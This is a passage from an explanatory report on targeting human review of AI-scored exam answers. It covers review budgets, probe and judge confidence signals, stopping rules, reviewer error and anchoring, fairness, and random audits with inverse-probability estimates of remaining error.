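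### Why AUROC can hide a difference at small budgets

AUROC is another name for the AUC described earlier, the chance that a correct score has higher confidence than a wrong one. Gulati and Wunder proved that it is directly related to error recall:

average recall over all budgets = *e*/2 + (1 − *e*) × AUROC

Average recall is the chance that a randomly chosen error comes before a randomly chosen place in the review list. With probability *e*, that place holds another error, and the chosen error comes first half the time. With probability 1 − *e*, it holds a correct score, and the chosen error comes first with probability equal to the AUROC. For the exam board, average recall is 0.5 when the AUROC is 0.5 and 0.875 when the ranking is perfect.

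AUROC averages over all review budgets, so it gives as much weight to a budget of 80% as to one of 5%, though few organisations can review 80% of their scores. Suppose an AI gives 100 scores, of which 10 are wrong. Signal A puts five of the errors in places 1 to 5 of the review list and the other five in places 51 to 55. Signal B puts five in places 21 to 25 and five in places 31 to 35. Both signals have an AUROC of 0.75. Signal A finds five errors in the first 5 checks, while signal B finds none, but after 35 checks signal B has found all ten and signal A still only five.

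A board should therefore compare signals at its own review budget. *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), a study of toxic comment moderation, compared signals at eight review fractions from 0.1% to 20%.

### A model's verdict and its internal activations

Gulati and Wunder tested this on three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model solved problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and MATH, a harder set, then judged its own solutions. The prompt asked whether the solution was correct, and the judge's signal was the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

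The other signal was a probe, a small neural network that predicts from a model's internal activations whether an answer is right. It used activations recorded just before the model gave its verdict. These came from the 32 attention heads (components that pass information between words) that best separated right from wrong answers in the training data.

The next table compares the two signals. The last column gives the recall of a perfect selector at 5% review, which is 0.05/*e*.

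| Model and test | Wrong answers | AUROC, probe / judge | Recall at 5% review, probe / judge | Highest possible recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 6.1% | 0.879 / 0.848 | 0.487 / 0.263 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 8.1% | 0.858 / 0.873 | 0.402 / 0.308 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.8% | 0.813 / 0.697 | 0.227 / 0.120 | 0.28 |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 18.4% | 0.914 / 0.822 | 0.254 / 0.200 | 0.27 |
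| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 27.0% | 0.888 / 0.848 | 0.170 / 0.157 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 49.4% | 0.865 / 0.696 | 0.101 / 0.080 | 0.10 |

For Qwen on GSM8K, the judge had a slightly higher AUROC than the probe, though the difference could be due to chance. But with a 5% review budget, the probe found 43 of the 107 errors and the judge found 33. The judge must have found more errors than the probe at some larger budgets, because its average recall over all budgets was higher.

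In the last row, the probe's recall was only 2 points higher than the judge's, but the ceiling on recall was 0.10. Almost every answer that the probe selected was wrong, compared with about 79% of those that the judge selected.

Llama on GSM8K shows what these figures mean for accuracy. The model got 17.8% of the answers wrong, so its accuracy before review was 82.2%. The probe's recall of 0.227 gives 1 − 0.178 × (1 − 0.227), or 86.2%. The same calculation for the other rules gives:

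| Selection at 5% review | Checks that find an error | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 18% | 83.1% |
| Judge | 43% | 84.3% |
| Probe | 81% | 86.2% |
| Perfect selector | 100% | 87.2% |

The probe therefore achieved about 77% of the possible improvement over random choice, and the judge about 30%.

With larger budgets, the results depended on the model and the test. At 10% review, the probe was ahead in all six cases, but its lead was clearly larger than chance in only four. On GSM8K, its lead over the judge in residual error grew for Llama but shrank towards zero for Gemma and Qwen, and at 20% neither of the shrinking leads was distinguishable from chance. On MATH, the probe stayed ahead at every budget reported. The judge probably caught up for Gemma and Qwen on GSM8K because there were few errors left for the probe to find. Both models got fewer than 10% of the answers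 wrong, so a perfect selector would have found every error within a 10% budget.

The probe also needs far more preparation than the judge, which needs no training on marked answers. The researchers trained the probe on about 6,900 to 7,500 marked answers for each model and test. When they trained it on one test and used it on the other, its AUROC was 0.040 to 0.270 lower than when they trained and used it on the same test. The largest drop was for Llama's probe on MATH, from 0.865 to 0.595. The judge beat the transferred probe in five of six cases. The two tests also differed in the models' numerical precision and the permitted answer length, so the change of problems may not be the only cause of the drop. A board that used such a probe would still need to test it on marked answers from each new exam.

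In another experiment, the models solved some GSM8K problems again by taking a majority vote over five new attempts. For Llama, doing this for every problem corrected 120 answers and made 28 right answers wrong, which raised accuracy from 82.5% to 89.5%. A selector that knew the outcomes in advance would reach 91.7% after sending 9.2% of the problems. Accuracy would then stay flat until only those 28 problems were left, and sending them would lower it to 89.5%. Human reviewers could lower accuracy in the same way if they changed right scores to wrong ones.

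### Corrections that leave a global score wrong

The formulas above count single scores. A global score combines several of these, so correcting one may leave the global score unchanged or even make it worse. Singla and colleagues give this as one reason random sampling improved accuracy so little in their experiment.

Take candidate Z, whose six answers deserve the levels 2, 2, 2, 2, 3 and 3. The total is 14 and the mean 2.33, which rounds to a global score of 2. The machine gives one of the 2s a 3 and one of the 3s a 2. Two of its scores are wrong, but the total is still 14 and the global score is right. What happens next depends on which errors the examiners correct:

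| Corrected answers | Total | Mean | Global score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 14 | 2.33 | 2 (right) |
| Only the one scored too high | 13 | 2.17 | 2 (right) |
| Only the one scored too low | 15 | 2.50 | 3 (wrong) |
| Both | 14 | 2.33 | 2 (right) |

An examiner who hears only the answer that the machine scored too low will correct it accurately and give Z the wrong result.

Candidate W's total should be 15, which gives a global score of 3, but the machine scored two answers one level too low and gave a total of 13. Correcting one of them raises the total to 14, which still gives a global score of 2, so W gets the right result only if examiners correct both.

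If the board gives every answer the same independent chance of review, the probability of a right global score is *b* for a candidate with a single decisive error. For W it is *b*², and for Z it is 1 − *b*(1 − *b*):

| Candidate | 20% reviewed | 50% reviewed | 80% reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decisive error | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| W (both corrections needed) | 4% | 25% | 64% |
| Z (offsetting errors) | 84% | 75% | 84% |

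So even under random sampling, the curve for global scores may not be straight. Most of the gains from candidates like W come late, and candidates like Z lose accuracy before regaining it. This may be why random sampling in the exam study gained more per tenth between 60% and 80% than it did earlier.

A board can avoid half-corrected candidates by having examiners listen to all six answers of each candidate it selects. If it selects candidates at random, accuracy again rises in a straight line with the share reviewed. For baseline BERT, which got 34% of the global scores wrong, reviewing 60% of the candidates in full would give an accuracy of 66% + 0.6 × 34%, or about 86%. Reviewing 60% of the answers at random gave 84%. But full review takes six checks per candidate, which is wasteful if one answer is likely to decide the result. Examiners could instead start with that answer and listen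 to the others only if they change its score.

Correcting only some scores can also harm comparisons between candidates. If a machine scores every candidate one level too low, their order is still right, but once examiners raise some of the scores, those candidates move ahead of others who are just as good. *ActiveClean* (2016), a paper on cleaning data for machine learning, describes a similar problem. If a fault has shifted all the values of one variable, a model trained on a mixture of corrected and uncorrected records can be less accurate than one trained on the uncorrected data.

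### When to stop reviewing

As the gains level off, the last part of a budget may not be worth spending. A board should continue checking only while the expected gain from the next check exceeds its cost. For a single score, this gain is the chance that the score is wrong multiplied by the value of correcting it.

Suppose a check costs £2 and a correction is worth £10. The board should stop checking when the chance of an error falls below 20%. With the three levels described earlier, it would check 4,000 answers and leave the 2,000 most reliable ones, because a £2 check on those would gain £1 on average. If a correction were worth £6, the limit would be 33% and the board would stop after 2,000 checks.

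With random sampling, the board has no reason to stop partway, because every check has the same 25% chance of finding an error. If a correction is worth £10, each check is worth £2.50 on average, which is more than it costs, so the board should review every score. The average falls to £1.50 if a correction is worth £6, which is less than a check costs, so the board should then review none.

For global scores, the rule replaces the chance of an error with the expected reward of an answer multiplied by the value of a one-level change. Under this rule, a board that considers one check at a time might stop too early in a case like Candidate W's, where no single correction would change the result.

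Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening*, apply the same principle to people who read a ranked list of documents before making a decision. A reader should continue while

(chance that the next document provides relevant evidence) × (value of knowing the truth) > cost of reading it

The value of knowing the truth is the expected loss from having to decide without it. Suppose someone is looking for prior art, an earlier publication that would invalidate a patent. There is a 50% chance that it exists and, if it does, each document has a 10% chance of revealing it. A wrong decision is as bad as losing the time it takes to read 100 documents. Knowing the truth is then worth the time it takes to read 50. The next document has a 5% chance of containing the evidence, so reading it is worth 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 documents' reading time, which is more than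 the one document's reading time it takes.

Each time the reader finds no prior art in a document, the chance that any exists falls. After seven such documents, the chance is 32% and reading the next one is worth 1.05. After eight, these fall to 30% and 0.91, so the reader should stop. A reader who finds prior art should also stop, because more examples would not change the decision. In tests on patent searches and medical reviews, rules that weigh the value of the next document this way generally did better, after subtracting the effort of reading, than rules that stop after finding a set share of the relevant documents.

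A board can rank scores with uncalibrated confidences, but to decide when to stop, it needs to know how likely the next score is to be wrong. Oni and colleagues tested this by adding up each method's estimated chances of error among the unreviewed patients. With the record of clinicians' decisions, the estimate fell to 5% of the group when a median of 56% of patients had been reviewed. The true figure had reached 5% at 42%, so a team that relied on the estimate would have reviewed more patients than necessary. When it stopped, only 2.1% of patients would still have had wrong scores, and the figure was not above 5% in any group.

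The model's stated confidence worked much worse because it made the remaining error look too high. The estimated error did not fall below 5% until clinicians had reviewed 84% of the patients, 21 percentage points more than necessary. An overconfident exam grader would make the remaining error look too low, and the board would stop reviewing too soon.

The board can also check whether its results are still changing. *Targeted Review for AI-Assisted Biodiversity Surveys* (2026) compared three stopping criteria for a system that uses AI detections and human checks to estimate where species live. The expected gain from further review and the amount by which recent reviews had changed the estimates were both better guides than whether the statistical model's calculations had settled. Stricter limits on either of these two measures used more of the budget but brought the conclusions closer to the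 best the review achieved.

An exam board without calibrated confidences can use the error rate in its latest checks to decide when to stop. If examiners find 16 errors in the last 200 answers, the rate is 8%, with a margin of error of about 4 points. That is clearly below a limit of 20%, so the board can stop if its ranking is sound. With a limit of 10%, the result is too uncertain, and the board should check another batch before deciding.

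## When the human reviewer is wrong

The accuracy figures so far are mostly based on the assumption that human review never makes a score less accurate. In the SOPI experiment, the human scores used to correct the machine were also the standard for accuracy, so every reviewed score automatically counted as correct. In practice, an examiner hearing a recording for the first time may mishear it, apply the scale too strictly, or accept an incorrect machine score.

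### The signed gain of a check

The signed gain of a check is the chance that it turns a wrong score right minus the chance that it turns a right score wrong. There is a shortcut for calculating it. Answers that both the machine and the examiner score correctly count equally towards the accuracy of each, so they cancel, which leaves:

signed gain = examiner's chance of being right − machine's chance of being right

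Suppose the exam board can check one of two answers. The first is a mumbled recording on which the machine has a 50% chance of being wrong, but examiners also struggle with it and get it wrong 45% of the time. The second is clear, and the machine has a 30% chance of being wrong. If the errors of machine and examiner are independent, the two checks compare as follows:

| | Mumbled answer | Clear answer |
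|---|---|---|
| Machine wrong | 50% | 30% |
| Examiner wrong | 45% | 5% |
| Wrong score turned right | 0.50 × 0.55 = 27.5% | 0.30 × 0.95 = 28.5% |
| Right score turned wrong | 0.50 × 0.45 = 22.5% | 0.70 × 0.05 = 3.5% |
| Signed gain | 5 points | 25 points |

Uncertainty sampling would select the mumbled answer, although checking the clear one raises expected accuracy five times as much. If the machine's error rate on the mumbled answer were 40%, human review of it would lower expected accuracy by 5 points.

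Fallible examiners also change the shape of the accuracy curve. Take the three score levels on which the machine is right 60%, 75% and 90% of the time, and suppose examiners are right 85% of the time on all of them. The board starts with the least reliable level:

| Answers checked | Perfect examiners | Examiners right 85% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% |
| 2,000 | 88.3% | 83.3% |
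| 4,000 | 96.7% | 86.7% |
| 6,000 | 100% | 85% |

The last 2,000 checks make the results worse, because the machine is better than the examiners at that level.

The human-machine agreement matrix records disagreements but not who was wrong. If a board builds the matrix from one human rating per answer, score levels where examiners are inconsistent will look like levels where the machine is unreliable. Uncertainty sampling and reward sampling would then both send more answers at those levels to examiners.

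Improving the reviewers can help as much as improving the selection. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews for SNAP, the US food-assistance programme. When reviewers saw only the cases the AI flagged, raising the share of detectable errors that the AI flagged from 60% to 100% increased the number of jurisdictions that reached the target from 17 to 21. Raising the share of flagged errors that reviewers corrected from 60% to 100% had the same effect.

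### Triage and learning to defer

Comparing the two error rates case by case goes back at least to Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*. They studied photographs of the retina, which doctors and an algorithm used to decide whether a patient with diabetes needed to see an eye specialist. They took the correct answer to be the grade that several doctors had agreed on after discussion.

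Individual doctors were wrong about 5.5% of the time and the algorithm about 4%, but on about 5% of the images the doctors were less likely to be wrong than the algorithm. The best division of the images between the doctors and the algorithm lowered the error rate to about 3.5%, compared with about 4% under full automation. Some of this improvement came from second opinions, because each image left to the algorithm freed a doctor to give a second opinion on a harder one.

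Raghu and colleagues trained one small neural network to predict disagreement among doctors and another to predict the algorithm's errors. They divided the images by ranking them on the difference between the two predictions, which is the negative of the signed gain. This worked better than ranking by the algorithm's uncertainty alone, which itself beat both full automation and doctors working alone. Ranking by the true difference, which nobody knows in practice, did much better than either of these rankings.

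Later research calls this problem learning to defer. According to *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026), Mozannar and Sontag made it a single training problem in 2020, in which a model learns both to predict and to decide when to hand a case to a human. Unlike a confidence threshold, such a method usually includes an explicit model of the human's performance. An exam board could build a simple model of its examiners' performance from past answers that several examiners had marked.

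*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) models experts with limited capacity, so the penalty for sending them a case depends on how many are already waiting. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) challenge the more basic assumption that reviewers are equally accurate whatever mix of cases the selection rule sends them.

### How closely human raters agree

In Estonia's national school-leaving exam, two examiners mark each essay blind, and a third marks it if their scores differ by more than 30%. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 5.5% of 7,220 essays needed a third marking in 2023 and 8.5% of 7,672 in 2024. Of the few students who appealed, 51% got a higher score in 2023 and 60% in 2024.

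Agreement between LLMs and humans varies far more. In *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) gathered 65 studies from January 2022 to August 2025. In the 38 studies for which they recorded QWK, it ranged from 0.00 to 0.97, and many values fell below 0.70, a common benchmark for automated scoring. Within a single study, QWK ranged from 0.03 to 0.59 depending on the model, prompt and dataset. The studies differed too much for Li and colleagues to calculate an average, and most used GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, which are now old.

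Newer models still have this problem. A team led by the University of Cambridge tested three systems, including the Claude and ChatGPT versions current in April 2026, on more than 750 psychology essays. The systems gave the same degree class as the examiners 35% to 65% of the time and often misjudged the best and worst essays.

Li and colleagues point out that low agreement can reflect poor human ratings as well as a poor model. A short calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose each examiner's score is the true score plus a random error, and that all examiners make errors of the same typical size, with none systematically harsher than the others. If the QWK between two examiners is *r*, a machine that always gave the true score would agree with one examiner at:

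highest measurable QWK = 2*r* / (1 + *r*)

Human raters agreed with each other at QWKs of 0.56 to 0.82 on the SOPI prompts, so even a perfect machine's agreement with a single rater would be only 0.72 to 0.90. When *r* is 0.70, the limit is 0.82, and comparing the machine with the average of two examiners would raise it to 0.90. A machine can also agree with one examiner more closely than a second examiner does and still make errors.

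The same problem affects accuracy after review. If a study used one examiner's scores to correct the machine and another's as the standard, accuracy with every score reviewed would equal the rate at which the two examiners agree, well short of 100%.

Comparisons with an average of human scores can mislead in the other direction. Karjus and colleagues measured how far LLM scores were from the average of two examiners, and compared this with the examiners' own distance from that average. But each examiner's score is part of the average, which pulls the average towards that score. If all errors are independent and follow the same bell curve, a third examiner of equal quality would typically be 1.7 times as far from the average as the first two. A model that is further from the average than the two examiners may therefore still be as good as another examiner.

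Five models scored trial essays by Estonian ninth- and twelfth-graders. Their total scores fell between the lowest and highest totals possible from combining the two examiners' marks 46% to 68% of the time for ninth-graders and 36% to 55% of the time for twelfth-graders. GPT-4.1 scored the twelfth-graders an average of 4.7 points out of 27 too high, a bias that an exam board could largely remove without any human checks.

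### Reviewers who see the AI score first

A reviewer who sees the AI's score before judging the work may be less likely to correct it if it is wrong. Psychologists call this pull towards a first value "anchoring". Automation bias is a related tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw an exercise marked 5 out of 10 and a list showing which of the exercise's five parts were correct. The mark should have been 8 in one version and 2 in the other. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the 5 and others that an AI had.

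Although the list made the right mark easy to work out, many teachers stayed close to the 5. When the 5 was too low, their marks were off by an average of 1.38 points if it was labelled as a colleague's and 1.58 points if it was labelled as an AI's. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the error was 22% larger under the AI label. When the 5 was too high, the label made no clear difference. A student whose mark is too low may therefore get less help from a reviewer if the mark came from an AI than if it came from a person. Because every teacher saw a mark first, the experiment cannot show how much better they would have done without one.

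Reviewers also catch some kinds of error more often than others. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The workers caught 82% of misspelt numbers and 77% of numbers from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke a reporting rule. They also did harm, because only 21% of them accepted a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone who did not understand the rules.

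Workers with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptics did. A bonus for the most accurate tenth made no difference, perhaps because it was only £0.75 or because the workers were already trying their best.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that gives figures for both corrections and harm. Twenty-seven radiologists rated images after seeing a suggested category that they believed came from an AI. The next table shows how often their final rating was right, and the break-even point, which is the probability of AI error above which checks fix more scores than they spoil. If reviewers fix a share *c* of wrong scores and spoil a share *d* of right ones, the break-even point is *d* / (*c* + *d*).

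| Experience | Right when AI was right | Right when AI was wrong | Break-even chance of AI error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 51% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 43% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 28% |

If examiners behaved like these radiologists, having them review a random sample of scores from an AI that is wrong 25% of the time would lower accuracy, even with the most experienced group. If 60% of the scores sent for review were wrong, accuracy on the checked answers would rise by about 20 percentage points with that group and 4 with the least experienced. Whether human review helps at all can therefore depend on how the scores are selected. These figures are based on radiologists using a simulated AI whose first ten suggestions were all correct, which probably made them trust it more.

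Showing reviewers the AI's reasons is a risky way to reduce their mistakes. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI answers against a document. They worked faster when shown either an LLM-written explanation or relevant passages from the document, but the explanations also made them rely more on the AI and miss more of its errors.

### Workload, rare errors and one-sided lists

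Reviewers may make fewer corrections when each one takes extra work. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, some workers had to type the right value whenever they rejected a figure. They rejected fewer figures than the other workers, so they missed more errors but also wrongly rejected fewer correct values. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, but the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for other factors. Beck and colleagues also cite earlier work in which time pressure strengthened anchoring.

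Reviewers could become complacent when errors are rare. Beck and colleagues ran a mild test of this by making the first three figures either all right or all wrong. They found no effect on the next seven, though longer runs may be different. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people overlook a category more often when it is rare. In one of its studies, individual labellers missed more than half of the target images when 10% of the images were targets. Asking more people did not help in that study. If each person misses a target 55% of the time, a majority vote of three independent people misses it 57% of the time.

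Pesenti and colleagues found the opposite pattern. They asked 226 people to classify 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. All the images came from a pool that a deferral method had marked for human judgment. The share of smooth galaxies was 50% for one group, 90% for another and 10% for the third.

People classified smooth galaxies correctly 72% of the time when half the images were smooth, but only 62% of the time when 90% were. After a long run of identical answers, they became more likely to switch to the wrong one, which suggests they expected a more even mix. Accuracy did not fall over the session, so tiredness is an unlikely explanation.

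Selection rules can produce one-sided lists. In one chest X-ray dataset, about 3% of training images showed a collapsed lung. When three deferral methods sent 10% of all cases to a human, they sent 38% to 48% of the collapsed-lung cases. An exam board's list of doubtful scores could likewise consist mostly of answers at one level. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling reviewers that the mix may be uneven.

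Neither experiment tested trained examiners or varied how often an AI score was wrong over a full day of marking. It is therefore still unknown whether rare machine errors make examiners careless.

### Blind second scoring

The obvious way to prevent anchoring is to hide the AI score until the examiner has entered a mark. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) used a simple version of this for handwritten university exams. The lecturer marked 35 anonymised papers before looking at any AI output, kept the two sets of scores in separate spreadsheets, and compared them only when both were final.

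Blind scoring also makes agreement informative. Suppose the machine is right on 75% of answers and a blind examiner on 90%, with independent errors. Both will be right on 67.5% of answers and exactly one on another 30%, and three times out of four that one will be the examiner. If the board always uses the examiner's mark, accuracy is 90%. If it sends disagreements to a second, equally accurate blind examiner and uses that mark, accuracy rises to at least 94.5%, which requires about 0.3 extra markings per answer. An examiner who has seen the machine's score may agree with it only because of anchoring, so the board would learn less from their agreement.

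Nobody appears to have run a randomised experiment comparing reviewers who see the AI's exam scores with reviewers who don't. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence, from a study of professional radiologists. Seeing an AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' diagnoses on average. They gave the predictions too little weight, the reverse of automation bias, and wrongly treated them as independent of what they had seen themselves. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can overcome these mistakes, each case should usually go to a human alone or to the AI alone, rather than to a human assisted by AI.

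Blind marking gives up any time that a suggested score would save, but for a speaking exam the saving is probably small because the examiner has to listen to the recording either way. Where reviewers need to see the AI's output, the review *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* advises recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then counting both corrections and changes from right to wrong. The difference between the two counts, divided by the number of cases, measures the AI's effect on the clinician. An exam board can measure the signed gain of its checks in the same way by comparing the machine's scores and the final scores with a trustworthy score, if it has one.

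### The fairness of checking only some candidates

Even if every check improved accuracy, equal work would still be scored by different procedures under selective review. Casey, for example, got a second rating and Leila did not. Palermo bases this objection on the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, under which test takers should receive comparable treatment in scoring. States often double-score 10% to 20% of answers to measure rater consistency, and the objection applies when they also use the second ratings to change scores.

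One reply is that equal procedures can produce unequal accuracy. In the earlier example, the machine is right on 60% of answers at its least reliable level and 90% at its most reliable. If examiners who are right 85% of the time check every answer at the least reliable level, the accuracy gap between the best- and worst-served candidates shrinks from 30 points to 15. On this view, fairness requires giving all candidates a similar chance of a correct result, which means more human attention for those whose answers are hard for the machine.

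This reply supports a fixed rule better than it supports a weighted draw, because a draw can treat identical answers differently. A board could defend the draw by saying that both answers had the same chance of being selected, but that would not help Leila.

The board could also use second ratings only to measure quality, and leave scores unchanged when the ratings disagree. Leila and Casey would then get the same treatment, but the board would publish scores it had reason to think were wrong. To avoid this choice, Palermo suggests that a board mix answers with known scores into each rater's work, find the raters who do badly on them, and rescore every answer those raters scored. Palermo also suggests adjusting scores statistically for differences between raters.

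Every candidate has the same right to appeal, but few use it. In Estonia, about 1% of candidates appealed in each of the two years, and more than half of them gained marks. Students who know the system or have confident parents may be more likely to appeal, which would make appeals a less fair way to select scores for review than choosing the doubtful ones.

The law may also require a minimum amount of human review. Karjus and colleagues interpret the EU's AI Act as ruling out fully automated grading of high-stakes exams without meaningful human control. If examiners check 20% of the answers, some candidates will be graded without a human hearing any of their answers. It is debatable whether supervising the system as a whole counts as meaningful human control in their case.

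Human error complicates the objection, because a check helps a candidate only if its signed gain is positive. A confidence model might assign lower confidence to answers from candidates with an uncommon accent, so that more of their answers go to examiners. This would help those candidates if the examiners handled the accent better than the machine did, and harm them if the examiners handled it worse. Before defending its rule as fair, a board would need to estimate the signed gain separately for such groups, using answers that several examiners had marked blind.

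## Random audits and the errors that remain

After a review, the exam board also needs to know how many wrong scores it is about to publish. It can't work this out solely from the answers picked for looking doubtful.

### Why a targeted set gives the wrong error rate

In the three-level exam used earlier, the machine is right on 75% of the answers. If all 1,200 checks go to the least reliable level, examiners find 480 errors and the machine appears only 60% accurate.

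Without further assumptions, these checks provide very little information about accuracy across the whole exam. Examiners have confirmed 720 scores and rejected 480. If the other 4,800 were all wrong, accuracy would be 12%, and if they were all right it would be 92%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) derives this range for any partial audit. Only random selection of the scores to check justifies a narrower range.

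A weighted draw is random, but a plain average of its results would still mislead the board. The uncertainty-weighted draw described earlier found 374 errors in 1,200 checks, which suggests an accuracy of 69%. With ten times as many answers and checks, the figure would still be 69%.

Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*, proved that such an average can stay wrong however many audits people carry out. They studied how to choose the best of several systems, such as customer-support setups, when an LLM judge scores every output and people audit some of them. The bias can even reverse the ranking. Suppose that auditors check every output the judge finds doubtful and a tenth of the rest, and that each system produces 1,000 outputs:

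| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Doubtful outputs, share right | 100, 20% | 400, 50% |
| Other outputs, share right | 900, 90% | 600, 90% |
| True accuracy | 83% | 74% |
| Outputs audited | 190 | 460 |
| Accuracy among audited outputs | 53% | 55% |

System A is 9 points better but looks 2 points worse, because more than half of its audited outputs come from its small doubtful group, where it does badly.

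### What 200 random checks can tell

In a random audit, the accuracy in the sample is a fair estimate of the accuracy overall. If examiners agree with a share *p* of *n* scores, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With 200 checks and 90% agreement, the margin of error is 4.2 points, so accuracy probably lies between 86% and 94%. The calculation doesn't use the AI's confidence, so the estimate is the same whether the grader reports 0.99 on every answer or reports no confidence values. The size of the exam hardly affects the margin, which is 4.1 points for 6,000 answers and 4.2 for six million.

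Halving the margin of error takes four times as many checks. Lower accuracy also widens the margin, to 6 points for a machine that is right 75% of the time. The formula fails when examiners find no errors, because it then gives a margin of zero. In that case, a common rule of thumb is to set the upper limit on the error rate at 3/*n*, or 1.5% for 200 checks.

To measure the errors that remain after a review, the board can audit a random sample of the unreviewed answers. Once examiners have corrected the 480 errors at the least reliable level, 1,020 errors remain among the other 4,800 answers, a residual error of 21%. An audit of 200 unreviewed answers would estimate that rate to within about 5.6 points. Since the unreviewed answers make up 80% of the exam, final accuracy would be 83%, give or take 4.5 points.

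Measuring the accuracy of global scores takes more checks because examiners have to mark all six answers of each sampled candidate. An audit of 200 candidates takes 1,200 checks, the board's entire budget. If the machine tends to make similar mistakes on the same voice, those 1,200 marks also measure its accuracy on single answers less precisely than marks from 1,200 different candidates would.

### Targeting and measuring with the same checks

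The board can target doubtful answers and still get a fair estimate if it knows each answer's inclusion probability and none of these probabilities is zero. When examiners correct an answer that had a 1 in 5 chance of selection, that correction stands for five like it. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, use this estimator:

estimate = mean AI score over all answers + (1/*N*) × Σ (human score − AI score) / *π*

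The sum runs over the checked answers, *N* is the number of all answers, and *π* is the inclusion probability of the checked answer.

Suppose there are only four answers, and the board decides on each one with a separate random draw:

| Answer | AI score | Human score | Inclusion probability | Weighted correction if checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 0.5 | 1 / 0.5 = 2 |
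| 4 | 2 | 4 | 0.8 | 2 / 0.8 = 2.5 |

The mean AI score is 3 and the mean human score, which the board doesn't know, is 3.75. If examiners check answers 1 and 4, the estimate is 3 + 2.5/4 = 3.625. Only answers 3 and 4 affect the result, so there are four possible estimates:

| Answers 3 and 4 | Probability | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Neither checked | 0.1 | 3.000 |
| Only 3 checked | 0.1 | 3.500 |
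| Only 4 checked | 0.4 | 3.625 |
| Both checked | 0.4 | 4.125 |

The probability-weighted average of the estimates is exactly the true value, 3.75, although each estimate is off. The average is correct however bad the AI scores are, because the corrections cancel the scores' bias on average.

The same method repairs the misleading figure of 69%. To estimate an error rate, the board starts from the assumption that every score is right and counts each error it finds 1/*π* times:

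| Past agreement | Answers checked | Inclusion probability | Errors found | Each error counts as | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 155 of 2,000 | 0.078 | 16 | 12.9 | 206 |
| 75% | 396 of 2,000 | 0.198 | 99 | 5.1 | 500 |
| 60% | 649 of 2,000 | 0.325 | 259 | 3.1 | 798 |

The total is 1,504 errors, or 25% of the answers, which gives the right accuracy of 75%.

The condition that no probability is zero rules out some of the selection methods described earlier. A strict ranking gives every answer below the cut-off a probability of zero, and uncertainty sampling does the same to answers at a score level with perfect past agreement. Reward sampling avoids zeros, but its smallest probabilities can be too low to be useful. In the earlier example, 600 checks reached only about 20 of the 5,000 answers with no expected reward, so each error found among those 20 would count as 250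 errors and lower the estimated accuracy by about 4 points.

The board must also record the probabilities when it draws the sample. If it draws answers one after another without replacement, as Singla and colleagues did, the inclusion probabilities are not exactly proportional to the weights. glide-py's *Samplers*, a guide to software for this kind of estimate, describes a simpler procedure that makes a separate random draw for each answer. The number of checks then varies, mostly between 1,140 and 1,260 in the exam example. To stay within the budget, the software can shuffle the answers and stop when the budget runs out.

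### Which inclusion probabilities are best

Zrnic and Candès give the variance of their estimator as

(1/*N*) × [ Var(human score) + average of (human score − AI score)² × (1/*π* − 1) ]

Only the second term depends on which answers the board checks. A large error with a small *π* makes this term large, so the board should check answers more often where it expects larger errors. The first term drops out if the board cares only about these 6,000 answers, not future ones like them.

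Let *u* be the root of the expected squared error on an answer. The board wants to minimize the sum of *u*²/*π* while the probabilities *π* add up to the budget. Raising *π* slightly for one answer reduces the sum at a rate of *u*²/*π*². If this rate were higher for one answer than for another, moving some probability to the first would reduce the sum further. The rates are therefore equal at the best allocation, so *π* is proportional to *u*, and an answer with twice the *u* is twice as likely to be checked.

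For right-or-wrong scores, the board can use each level's past accuracy as its prediction. Then *u* is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is 0.30, 0.43 and 0.49 for the three levels. The least reliable level should therefore get only 1.6 times as many checks as the most reliable one, whereas the weights in uncertainty sampling differ by a factor of almost five. Uncertainty sampling is designed to find errors, so it checks reliable answers less than a rule designed to count errors would.

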